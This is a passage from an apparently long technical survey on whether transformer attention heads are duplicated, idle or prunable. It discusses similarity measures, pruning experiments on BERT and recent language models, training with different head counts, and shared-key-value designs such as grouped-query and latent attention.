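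The evidence that some heads are special is strongest before retraining, when the bad subnetworks did far worse than the good ones. Even then, agreement between seeds was low, so a head can be important in one fine-tuned copy of BERT and dispensable in another, although both started from the same pretrained weights. Showing that a particular head is special to a task therefore requires evidence from several fine-tuned copies.

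## Measuring duplicated and idle heads

Removing a head shows what a model loses without it, but not whether the head was duplicated or idle. An experimenter can look for both in the intact model by comparing heads and measuring how much each one adds to the residual stream. Comparing heads is difficult because two heads can match in attention pattern, output or effect on predictions, and a pair that matches in one respect may differ in another.

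### Three kinds of similarity

For each position it updates, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions it reads. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two such sets of weights, p and q, by measuring how far each lies from their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where m = (p + q) / 2

The divergence is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if the heads attend to entirely different positions. Averaging it over many tokens gives a distance between two heads.

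Two heads with a distance of 0 have the same attention but can still write different information. Suppose both put all their weight on the word "Paris", whose vector is (3, 5). The first entry encodes that the word names a city, and the second that it has to do with France. Head A's value and output matrices copy only the first entry, so it writes (3, 0), while head B's copy only the second, so it writes (0, 5). Two heads can also write the same output while attending to different words, if those words have the same vector.

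Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares outputs. Let X and Y be tables of two heads' outputs, with a row for each token and a column for each entry, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 0 if no entry of one head's output correlates with any entry of the other's, and 1 if the two outputs match after rotation and rescaling. Because CKA ignores rotation, a value of 1 means that the heads carry the same information. They may still write it to separate parts of the residual stream, and later layers may read only one of these. Linear reconstruction is a more flexible test, since it measures how well several heads together can predict another head's output.

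The third comparison concerns predictions. An experimenter can remove each head separately, record how much the loss rises on every example, and correlate the results for two heads. But a high correlation doesn't show duplication. If one head finds a name and another copies it, removing either breaks the same answers, although the heads do different jobs. Removing duplicates one at a time may hardly change the loss, which leaves little to correlate. Joint removal is more informative:

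interaction = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

Here D is the rise in loss. Suppose removing both heads raises the loss by 1. If they are duplicates, and removing either one alone doesn't raise the loss, the interaction is 1. For the finding and copying heads, removing either one alone raises the loss by 1, so the interaction is −1. A head and its backup have a positive interaction, as duplicates do.

### Similar attention in BERT

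In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark and colleagues (2019) calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between all pairs of BERT's 144 heads and mapped the heads in two dimensions, placing those with similar attention close together. The heads formed several clear clusters, and heads from the same layer were often near each other. Clark and colleagues suggest that dropout on the attention weights during training may have caused this apparent redundancy. The map doesn't show how many heads are near-copies, and two dimensions can't reproduce all the distances exactly.

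Some of the similarity may come from heads that are idle at the time. BERT's input contains markers, written [SEP], that separate and end passages of text. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention goes to these markers. If heads attended evenly, two markers in a passage of 128 tokens would get only 1/64 of it. Clark and colleagues argue that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and is right 87% of the time, but in the same head, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. From layer 5 onward, the gradients also indicate that changing the attention to [SEP] hardly affects BERT's predictions.

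Average divergence can make two heads look like duplicates when both are idle on most tokens. Suppose two heads put all their weight on [SEP] for 90% of tokens and on entirely different words for the other 10%. Their average divergence is only 0.1, even though their attention doesn't overlap at all on the tokens where they are active. Comparing them only on those tokens would avoid the problem.

The measured divergence between heads also depends on the input text. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) reports slightly smaller divergences on program code than on English, possibly because code repeats its tokens and syntax more often.

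In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) consider redundancy between BERT's heads promising for pruning, and cite fine-tuning experiments on the GLUE tasks as support. However, good scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence that a measure has found duplicate heads, because fine-tuned BERT also does well after random pruning.

### Reusing attention patterns across layers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers*, compared heads in different layers. Their measure adds up the differences between two heads' weights at each position and halves the sum. It then averages the results over the n positions and subtracts the average from 1:

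similarity = 1 − (1/n) Σₚ ½ Σᵢ |A(p, i) − B(p, i)|

A(p, i) and B(p, i) are the weights that the two heads give to position i when updating position p. A similarity of 0.6 means that 40% of one head's attention weight would have to move to match the other's.

Heads in adjacent layers were the most alike. In a BERT with 24 layers of 16 heads, Bhojanapalli and colleagues matched each head with the most similar head in the previous layer. The best match in a layer had a similarity of around 0.8, the fifth-lowest around 0.6 and the lowest less than 0.5. They conclude that most heads compute similar attention to heads in the previous layer. That is a generous reading of 0.6, particularly since each value is the highest of 16 comparisons. The similarity score also has the same problem with markers as the divergence, because two heads that mostly attend to [SEP] will score high.

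The similarity between heads comes from training. Random query and key matrices produce quite different attention patterns, and a six-layer BERT trained on random data had less similar heads than one trained on Wikipedia, whichever data the researchers used to compare the heads. So the structure of language seems to encourage layers to repeat one another's attention patterns.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues then trained models that copy attention weights instead of recomputing them. In one version of the 12-layer BERT, layers 2 to 7 all use the attention weights of layer 1. Half of the model's heads therefore have no queries or keys of their own, but every head keeps its own value matrix. This model scored 85.27% on MultiNLI, compared with 85.32% for standard BERT. On two versions of the SQuAD question-answering test, it scored 0.3 and 0.8 points lower. In English-to-German translation, copying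 half of the heads' attention weights in four of the six layers lowered BLEU from 39.22 to 39.05.

These results strongly support sharing attention patterns, but they don't show that half of BERT's heads are duplicates. A head that copies another head's pattern still extracts its own information from the tokens, like heads A and B in the "Paris" example, and pruning the head would delete that information. The models also learned with copied patterns from the start, so their other weights could adapt.

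High similarity between heads doesn't reliably predict that copying attention patterns from one layer to others will be harmless. The heads of a vision transformer, which processes pieces of an image as tokens, were more similar to one another than BERT's. Yet copying layer 1's patterns into the next six layers lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification test, from 84.5% to about 83.6%. This was a larger drop than BERT's on MultiNLI.

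### Shared query and key dimensions

Heads can also share the ingredients of their attention without attending alike. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention: Collaborate Instead of Concatenate*, start from the observation that heads learn overlapping query and key projections. They propose a layer with one set of query and key dimensions for all heads, in which each head has its own weight for every dimension:

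score of head h = Σ_d m(h, d) · q(i, d) · k(j, d)

Here q(i, d) and k(j, d) are the shared query and key entries in dimension d for positions i and j, and m(h, d) is the weight that head h gives to that dimension.

Suppose head A needs dimensions 1 and 2 and head B needs dimensions 2 and 3. Separate heads would store four dimensions, but a shared set needs only three. Neither head duplicates the other, because each uses a dimension the other doesn't. This redundancy lets a designer shrink the query and key matrices, but it doesn't make either head prunable.

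### Rebuilding a removed head from the others

Reconstruction tests duplication more directly. Flynn, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *STAT*, prune a trained transformer by choosing heads whose outputs the remaining heads can replace, then adjusting the output matrix to make the replacement. The adjustment follows from simple algebra. Let H₁ be the outputs of the heads to keep and H₂ those of the heads to remove, before multiplication by their output matrices W₁ and W₂. If a matrix T predicts the removed outputs from the others, so that H₂ ≈ H₁T, then

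H₁W₁ + H₂W₂ ≈ H₁(W₁ + TW₂)

The pruned layer uses W₁ + TW₂ as its new output matrix. The method finds T by least squares on sample texts, without gradient training.

To choose the heads, Flynn and colleagues put each head's outputs on the sample texts into a single column. They pick the column with the largest norm and subtract from each of the others the part that points in the same direction. They then pick the remainder with the largest norm and repeat. This procedure, called column-pivoted QR factorization, puts the heads that add least to the earlier choices last.

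A head can rank low because its output mostly repeats another head's or because its output is small. Suppose heads A, B and C have the columns (10, 0, 0), (9, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The method picks A first, then removes the part of each other column that lies along A. This leaves (0, 1, 0) of B and all of C, so both remainders have length 1. B's output is large but mostly repeats A's, while C's is small and repeats nothing. The method ranks them equally, so its ranking doesn't separate duplicated heads from nearly idle ones.

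Choosing heads this way can also miss duplicates. It compares only entries in the same position in each head's output, so two heads that carry the same information in a different order look unrelated. The least-squares step can predict each removed entry from all the remaining entries, whatever their positions. Flynn and colleagues found that they needed both steps to preserve BERT's accuracy.

On Llama-2-7B, their method raised perplexity from 5.12 to 5.62 when it removed 6.5% of the parameters, and to 6.43 when it removed 12.9%. The removed parameters include feed-forward neurons as well as heads, so these results don't show what share of heads the remaining heads can rebuild.

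A successful reconstruction also has a narrower meaning than duplication. It shows that the removed head's information is available elsewhere, but a frozen model may still depend on a head that reconstruction can replace almost perfectly. In the worked example at the start, removing one of two duplicated heads halved the answer's score. The correction would restore the score by doubling the other head's output weights, which are fixed in a frozen model.

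### Finding idle heads

Researchers can find idle heads without comparing the information in different heads. They often measure how much attention each head gives to the first token, which in many models is a special marker with no meaning of its own. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no word is relevant, and in that case most of the weight can go to the marker. If the marker's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is then close to zero too.

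Attention weights alone can be misleading about whether a head is idle. A head that puts 95% of its weight on a marker with a value vector of zero, and 5% on a word with a value vector of length 20, still outputs a vector of length 1. But a head that spreads its attention over many words outputs almost nothing if their value vectors are all tiny.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways to detect idle heads in 14 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The scores measured attention weights, value vectors or head outputs. The one that most often worked best divides the average length of a head's output by the average for its layer:

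relative size of head h = (average length of h's output) / (average length over all heads in the layer)

For each question, the researchers zeroed every head whose score passed a threshold. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best of the other eleven scores |
|---|---|---|
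| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

First-token attention was least reliable for identifying inactive heads in the OLMo models, which also use other tokens as attention sinks. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to include every head that gave the first token more than 7.7% of its attention on average. A head can exceed that threshold while giving most of its attention to other tokens, so the poor result is weak evidence about heads that attend mainly to the first token.

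The output score has a similar problem. Marking 15% of the same model's heads required a threshold of 0.457, which includes heads whose outputs are up to 46% as large as the layer's average. A head with an output that large is hardly idle. The average of 12.2% is therefore better read as the share of heads with fairly small outputs that the models could do without. It is also slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best score for each model on the same test they used to report the result.

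The share of heads that models could lose also depended on the test. It averaged 14.5% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and 21.4% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore regard the MMLU figure as conservative. But removing a truly idle head is harmless on every test, so some of the additional heads removed on PIQA may have been active but not needed for that test.

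### Idle on one text, active on another

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues score and select heads separately for each input, so the selected heads can differ from one question to the next. The average of 12.2% therefore doesn't mean that a developer could permanently delete 12.2% of a model's heads. The method also doesn't save computation, because it has to calculate a head's output to determine whether to discard it.

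*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia articles but active on code from GitHub. Zeroing it substantially worsens the model's predictions on the code. An experimenter who tested only Wikipedia would call this head idle, although the model depends on it for other text. Two of the four reasons for prunability would then apply to the same head, because it is idle on Wikipedia and the test omits code.

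In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, fewer heads passed the first-token threshold as the text got longer, because each new token gave the heads another position to attend to. The share of heads with small outputs fluctuated in short texts and stabilized in longer ones.

### Pruning heads that rest on the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed such heads permanently. They calculated each head's average attention to the start marker on MMLU questions, then zeroed the output weights of the highest-scoring heads, except in the first and last layers. When they first removed heads one at a time, removing a high-scoring head had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, while removing some low-scoring heads lowered it. High-scoring heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, which fits Liu and Liu's success in pruning attention near the top of a model.

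The next table gives the results of removing 12.5% of the heads together, without retraining. The multiple-choice column averages eight tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% |

The pruned models performed almost as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions, but Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its accuracy on GSM8K, which requires a written solution. Sok and colleagues call heads with high scores functionally redundant, but this fits only the multiple-choice results. In Llama-3.1-8B, pruning the same share by the size of weights and inputs raised perplexity only to 8.5, so attention to the start marker did not identify the heads that mattered least for predicting text.

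Part of the damage may come from removing a constant. In a decoder-only model, the start marker can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same for every text. A head that puts all its attention there adds the same vector every time. If that vector is large, later layers may depend on it, as in Nanda's example of a constant offset. Sok and colleagues zeroed the heads and did not rescale the remaining outputs. Replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero would show how much of the loss on GSM8K came from missing offsets.

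In some models, performance fell quickly as more heads were removed. With 25% of heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 65.3% to 52.4%, while Gemma-3-4B's fell only from 59.7% to 58.0%.

### How much idleness and duplication explain

In recent language models, probably at most about a tenth of the heads can be removed because they are idle on a typical input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' average of 12.2% on MMLU is the best available starting point, but it includes heads with moderately large outputs. The share of heads that are idle on nearly all inputs must be smaller still. These figures can't be subtracted from the 40% of heads that Michel and colleagues removed from BERT, because BERT is a different model and was tested on MultiNLI rather than MMLU. BERT's heads often attend to [SEP], which suggests that many of them are idle on many tokens, but a head that is active on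 only one token in ten can still matter.

Duplication is harder to quantify. Similar attention patterns are common, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues' models worked well with half of their patterns copied. There is much less evidence of duplicated outputs, because attention measures ignore the value matrices and Flynn and colleagues' reconstruction results combine heads with neurons. An estimate would require measuring, for every prunable head in the same frozen model, the size of its output, how well the other active heads reproduce that output, and the damage from removing the head together with those others.

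## Training models with many heads, few heads or one

Researchers trained most of the models in the previous sections with a full set of heads, at least for a while, before removing or comparing any. Having several heads may make learning easier even if one would be enough after training. Testing this requires training models with different numbers of heads.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

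Ideally, the models would have equal parameters, head width, depth and training, and differ only in the number of heads. Attention layers don't allow this. For L attention layers with H heads of width w, and a residual stream of width d, the number of attention weights is

4 · L · H · w · d

Changing the number of heads per layer also means changing the width of each head, the number of parameters or the number of layers. Vaswani and colleagues made the heads narrower as they added more. Behnke and Heafield kept the width fixed and let the number of parameters fall. Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, spread the same total number of heads over more layers. In each case, the accompanying change could explain the results instead of the number of heads per layer.

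### Different numbers of heads per layer

Vaswani and colleagues trained English-German translation models with 1 to 32 heads per layer and the same amount of computation.

| Heads per layer | Width of each head | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

The model with one wide head scored lowest, 0.9 BLEU below the best models. Going from 16 heads to 32 also lowered the score, possibly because the heads were too narrow.

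Two further models help separate the effect of the number of heads from that of their width. Both kept eight heads with values of width 64 but had narrower queries and keys. With queries and keys of width 32, the eight-head model scored 25.4 and the 16-head model in the table scored 25.8. With width 16, the eight-head model scored 25.1 and the 32-head model scored 25.4. More heads therefore helped at equal query and key width, although the models with more heads also had 5 to 7 million more parameters.

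Behnke and Heafield trained larger English-German models with 16, 8, 4 and 2 heads per layer, all of width 64. Average BLEU over three test sets was 30.1, 30.4, 29.8 and 29.5. Going from 16 heads to two removes about 66 million weights, nearly a third of the 213 million that Vaswani and colleagues give for this architecture. The loss of 0.6 BLEU is small for such a cut, and it could be due entirely to the model having fewer parameters.

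A translation model of this kind can therefore learn to work with two heads per layer. Yet when Michel and colleagues pruned a trained model with 16 heads per layer, they could remove only about 20% of the heads before performance noticeably dropped. Much of a trained model's dependence on its heads seems to come from having been trained with them rather than from the demands of the task.

Some of the extra heads don't have to learn where to attend. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) compares four encoders for German-English translation in both directions. With six layers in both the encoder and the decoder, two encoders that combined seven fixed attention patterns with one learned head per layer performed almost as well as one with eight learned heads per layer. The fourth, which had a single learned head per layer and no fixed patterns,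 did slightly but consistently worse. The benefit of several heads in these encoders came largely from having several attention patterns, which is consistent with Voita and colleagues' finding that some heads are positional.

### Pruned models against models trained from scratch

The models that Voita and colleagues trained from scratch, mentioned under random pruning, had the same number of heads in each layer as the models they pruned.

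| Training text | Heads | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 | 0.15 |
| WMT | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 | 0.41 |
| WMT | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 | 0.50 |
| WMT | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 | 0.49 |
| Subtitles | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 | 0.01 |
| Subtitles | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 | 0.25 |
| Subtitles | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 | 0.43 |

The pruned models always performed better than models that started with few heads, and the gap was larger when fewer heads were left. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few. With many heads, more of them can start to learn something useful, and pruning can then keep the best.

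However, the pruned models had trained to convergence with all 144 heads before pruning began, and Voita and colleagues don't report training the new models for as long in total. The pruned models also kept the feed-forward blocks and word vectors trained in the full model. A better control would train the new models for as long as the initial training and pruning phases combined. Behnke and Heafield's lottery-ticket experiment has a similar problem, since the early training with all heads may account for the advantage they found.

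Even without these objections, the effect is modest. On WMT, a 26-head model trained from scratch scored 1.19 BLEU below the full model. Pruning the full model to 26 heads instead reduced that gap by 0.49 BLEU, or about two fifths.

### When heads become removable

Michel and colleagues trained a German-English model with eight heads per layer. At each epoch, they removed increasing shares of its heads in order of the gradient score and measured BLEU relative to the unpruned model at the same epoch.

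In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. By about epoch 10, a group of less important heads had formed, and from then on the model kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed. This is a loose criterion, since it allows a model that scores 30 BLEU to lose 3 to 4.5 points.

Michel and colleagues conclude that most heads are about equally important at first and that the important ones emerge early, but not immediately. The results from early in training could also mean that the gradient score did not yet rank heads well. If the ranking was nearly random, performance would fall steadily as heads were removed, even if some heads mattered much more than others. Removing heads at random at each epoch would show how much the ranking helped.

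Simpler models show how training can produce removable heads. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes attention models that learn to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The trained heads fell into three groups: positive, negative and dummy. Positive and negative heads had similar attention patterns but opposite signs, so together they computed a difference between two averages, which one head can't do. Dummy heads had matrices close to zero, so they did almost nothing and pruning them would be harmless. Models with several heads did better than models with one, but the exact number hardly mattered. These patterns appeared early in training and persisted, as in the translation model.

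Redundant heads can be harmful. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a one-layer model in which heads specialize in stages, and the redundant ones keep adding noise to the output unless the attention function suppresses them. Both models are far simpler than a translation transformer, so they show what can happen during training but not how often.

### One head per layer in a deeper model

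Heads in the same layer can't use one another's outputs, because they all receive the same input. If heads are in successive layers, a later one can use an earlier one's output. Liu and colleagues rebuilt three models with one head of width 64 and a smaller feed-forward block in each layer, keeping the total numbers of heads and parameters nearly the same.

| Model and test | Original heads × layers | Score | Single-head version | Score |
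|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German translation (BLEU) | 8 × 6 in each half | 27.9 | 1 × 48 in each half | 28.4 |
| BERT-base, MultiNLI (%) | 12 × 12 | 84.4 | 1 × 144 | 85.2 |
| BERT-base, SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 12 × 12 | 80.4 | 1 × 144 | 82.5 |
| BERT-large, MultiNLI (%) | 16 × 24 | 86.3 | 1 × 384 | 87.7 |
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 16 × 24 | 84.3 | 1 × 384 | 85.7 |

The deeper models scored higher on every test in the table, but they were hard to train. The translation model and the 384-layer BERT failed to converge until Liu and colleagues used Admin, a method of choosing the starting weights. The 144-layer BERT converged without Admin, but only with one setting of its starting weights. Its scores were about the same with and without Admin, so the improvement does not seem to come from Admin.

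Liu and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of multi-head attention is stable training, because it fits the same number of heads into fewer layers. Their results support this for the models they tested. But the single-head version of BERT-large still has 384 heads, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn with fewer. The gain also may not come from attention, because splitting the feed-forward blocks gave the translation encoder 48 nonlinear steps instead of six. A version that split only those blocks would show how much this helped.

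The deeper translation model also took about twice as long to train, because a processor can compute the heads in a layer at the same time but has to compute the layers one after another.

*Leaner Transformers* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its redesigned models have more heads but fewer layers and parameters, and they keep their accuracy. Both results suggest that parallel heads make a transformer easier to train, but neither shows that more heads or more depth is better in general.

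### How narrow a head can be

Adding heads without adding parameters makes each head narrower, which limits the attention patterns it can produce. For a text of n tokens, a head of width w computes an n-by-n table of scores by multiplying an n-by-w table of queries by a w-by-n table of keys. The rank of the score table, which is its number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed w. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves that a head of width n or more can produce any pattern of positive weights if the token vectors are linearly independent, but that a narrower head sometimes can't.

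Their example has two tokens with one-entry vectors, 1 and 0, and a head of width 1. The second token's query is 0 whatever the head learns, so both of its scores are 0 and the softmax gives each token half the attention. The head can't produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for that token.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained 24-layer BERT models with different head counts and widths.

| Width of residual stream | Heads × width | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MultiNLI (%) |
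|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 × 128 | 336 million | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 × 64 | 336 million | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 336 million | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 × 128 | 168 million | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 16 × 128 | 218 million | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 8 × 256 | 218 million | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 × 128 | 319 million | 90.95 | 84.9 |

At a fixed 336 million parameters, models with more, narrower heads did slightly worse. With head width fixed at 128, models with more heads generally did better, but the number of parameters nearly doubled. The cleanest comparison is between the two models with 218 million parameters, where doubling the number of heads worked as well as doubling their width. This suggests that, within this range, the total size of the attention layers matters more than how it is split into heads.

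The theorem also covers patterns that a language model may never need. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) cites a proof that a head width of about log n is enough for any sparse pattern over n tokens. Most transformers have heads 64 to 128 wide, while log₂ n is only 16 for a text of 65,536 tokens.

But some tasks do need wide heads. Amsel and colleagues study one in which the model receives a query vector and has to return the nearest of several other vectors. A single head as wide as the vectors can do this by taking dot products with the query. A narrow head sees only part of each vector and can miss the part that decides which is closest. For vectors with d entries and heads of width r, the number of narrow heads needed for a relative error of ε grows roughly as

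(d / r)^(1/ε)

If d/r is 8 and we ignore constants, an error of 1/2 takes about 64 heads and an error of 1/4 takes about 4,096. The proof covers only one layer, but standard transformers with several layers also struggled to learn the task with narrow heads. The vectors in this task point in random directions, so every entry matters equally. This is probably less true of language, where a head can often find the right word from a few features.

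*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) found the same kind of limit in training. Transformers could not learn to do regression from examples in the prompt unless the head width was close to the number of input dimensions.

### Tasks that one head can't do efficiently

Other tasks favour several heads. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) considers the task of finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list. A head can find the smallest by giving small numbers much more weight than large ones, and the largest by doing the reverse. A single head has only one set of attention weights, so it can't easily do both.

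Suppose a linear classifier reads each answer from the head's output. Hsu and Xu prove that one head then needs

d · (1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min(⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋)

where d is the width of the value vectors, p is the number of binary digits after the point in each entry, ℓ is the greatest length of a value vector, M is the largest number allowed, and n is the length of the list. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Two heads need a width of only about 8 ln M each, with whole-number entries. As M and n grow, the gap becomes exponential.

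The theorem rules out little at moderate sizes. For lists of 201 numbers between 1 and 10,001, the right side of its inequality is 100. Each head in the two-head solution has a width of 74 and a left side of about 304, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single head with the same resources.

A second task asks whether exactly one of two bits is 1. For the inputs 00 and 11, a head outputs the value vectors v₀ and v₁. For 01 and 10, it outputs a weighted average, which lies on the line between them. No linear classifier can put the middle of a line on one side and both ends on the other, however wide the head is. Two heads can do it, because one can detect that both bits are 1 and the other that at least one is. Hsu and Xu extend this to deciding whether n bits contain an odd number of 1s. If a polynomial reads the output of the heads, then

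degree of the polynomial × number of heads ≥ n

Eight heads with a linear readout are enough for eight bits, and so are four heads with a quadratic readout. Heads and later computation can therefore substitute for each other, which limits what the result implies for transformers, where a feed-forward block follows each attention layer. Hsu and Xu note that one head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function if the head is wide or precise enough.

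*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) analyses how much total query and key width a layer needs to store a given number of relations between tokens. It warns that splitting this width among many tiny heads can leave each head too limited.

### Extra heads as an aid to learning

*Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) directly tests whether extra heads help when one head is enough, which none of the tasks above shows. The researchers generated data with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, and trained larger models to reproduce it. Models with more heads learned the task better. Adding layers made the results worse, and a full transformer layer did not do significantly better than single-layer linear attention. This is the clearest evidence that redundant heads can help training, although it comes from artificial data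 and attention without a softmax.

*Leaner Transformers* argues that one possible reason is that several heads improve the condition number of an attention layer. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio between the most and the least it can stretch a vector. A high ratio tends to slow down gradient descent. For example, with the loss 100a² + b², the learning rate can't exceed 0.005 without overshooting in a, and at that rate b shrinks by only 1% per step. With the loss a² + b², much larger steps would reduce both quickly. The paper proves that using several heads lowers the condition number of attention layers and confirms the effect in trained models.

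Deora, Ghaderi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-head Attention* that, if the data meet certain conditions, gradient descent on a one-layer model with several heads converges and the trained model does well on new data. They don't show that training with one head fails, so the result isn't a comparison between many heads and one.

If extra heads mainly help training, some heads in a finished model may be prunable because they were needed only during training. But the same heads could instead be duplicates or backups, and the training comparisons don't distinguish between these explanations.

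### Sharing keys and values between heads

Developers of large language models have mostly kept many heads but made them share some of their parts. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all previous tokens to avoid recomputing them. With H heads of width w, this takes 2 · H · w numbers per token in every layer, which can fill much of a processor's memory when the text is long.

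Multi-query attention, which Shazeer introduced in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), gives all heads in a layer the same keys and values, but each head keeps its own queries and output matrix. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. With G sets, the model stores 2 · G · w numbers per token.

Sharing keys and values between heads preserves the number of attention patterns, while pruning a head deletes its pattern. Two heads with the same keys but different queries can attend to different words, and their output matrices can write different information to the residual stream. Shazeer compared sharing with using fewer or narrower heads in English-German translation, and widened the feed-forward blocks to keep the number of parameters equal. The standard model scored 26.7 BLEU on development data and the multi-query model 26.5.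 Models that saved as much storage with fewer or narrower heads scored between 25.8 and 26.2.

A trained model can also be converted to use shared keys and values. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues averaged the key matrices and the value matrices within each group of heads, then continued training for 5% of the original steps. They tested T5-XXL, an encoder-decoder model, on summarization, translation and question answering. Its average score was 47.2 originally, 47.1 with eight groups and 46.6 with one shared set. The small loss doesn't show that the original keys and values were duplicates, because the remaining weights could adapt, as in pruning with retraining, and the encoder's self-attention kept all its keys and values.

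Sharing keys and values can lower scores more on other tests. *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) compares three models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained from scratch. On MMLU, the model with standard attention scored 45.2%, the one with eight groups 41.2% and the multi-query one 37.9%.

DeepSeek's alternative, latent attention, stores one compressed vector c for each token. Each head h has its own matrices for recovering keys and values from it:

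kₕ = Aₕc and vₕ = Bₕc

In latent attention, the heads compute their keys and values from one shared vector but can still extract different information from it. DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads of width 128, so standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token and layer. Latent attention stores 576, of which 64 encode position. In DeepSeek's larger comparison, a model with latent attention scored 59.0% on MMLU and one with standard attention scored 57.5%. Keys and values for many heads can therefore come from a much smaller vector without an obvious loss. This suggests that what the heads store is redundant, but not that whole heads are unnecessary.

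Open models from 2024 and 2025 show how far developers took this.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sets of keys and values per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 | 64 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 128 | One compressed vector |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 64 | One compressed vector |

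The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave Kimi K2 64 attention heads per layer, half as many as DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar design. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), doubling the number of heads lowered validation loss by 0.5% to 1.2% in tests, but going from 64 to 128 would have required 83% more computation to run the model on texts of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation.

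## Training methods that change how much heads overlap

Researchers can also keep the number of heads fixed and change the training, so that the heads overlap less or the model performs better when some are missing. These methods can help test whether heads are prunable because they duplicate one another. If they are, pruning should do more harm after training that reduces duplication and less after training that encourages it.

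### Penalties that push heads apart

Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, trained translation models to maximize the usual log-likelihood of the correct translation plus a disagreement score D. They tried three versions of D:

D_value = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Vᵢ, Vⱼ)

D_position = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sum(Aᵢ × Aⱼ)

D_output = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

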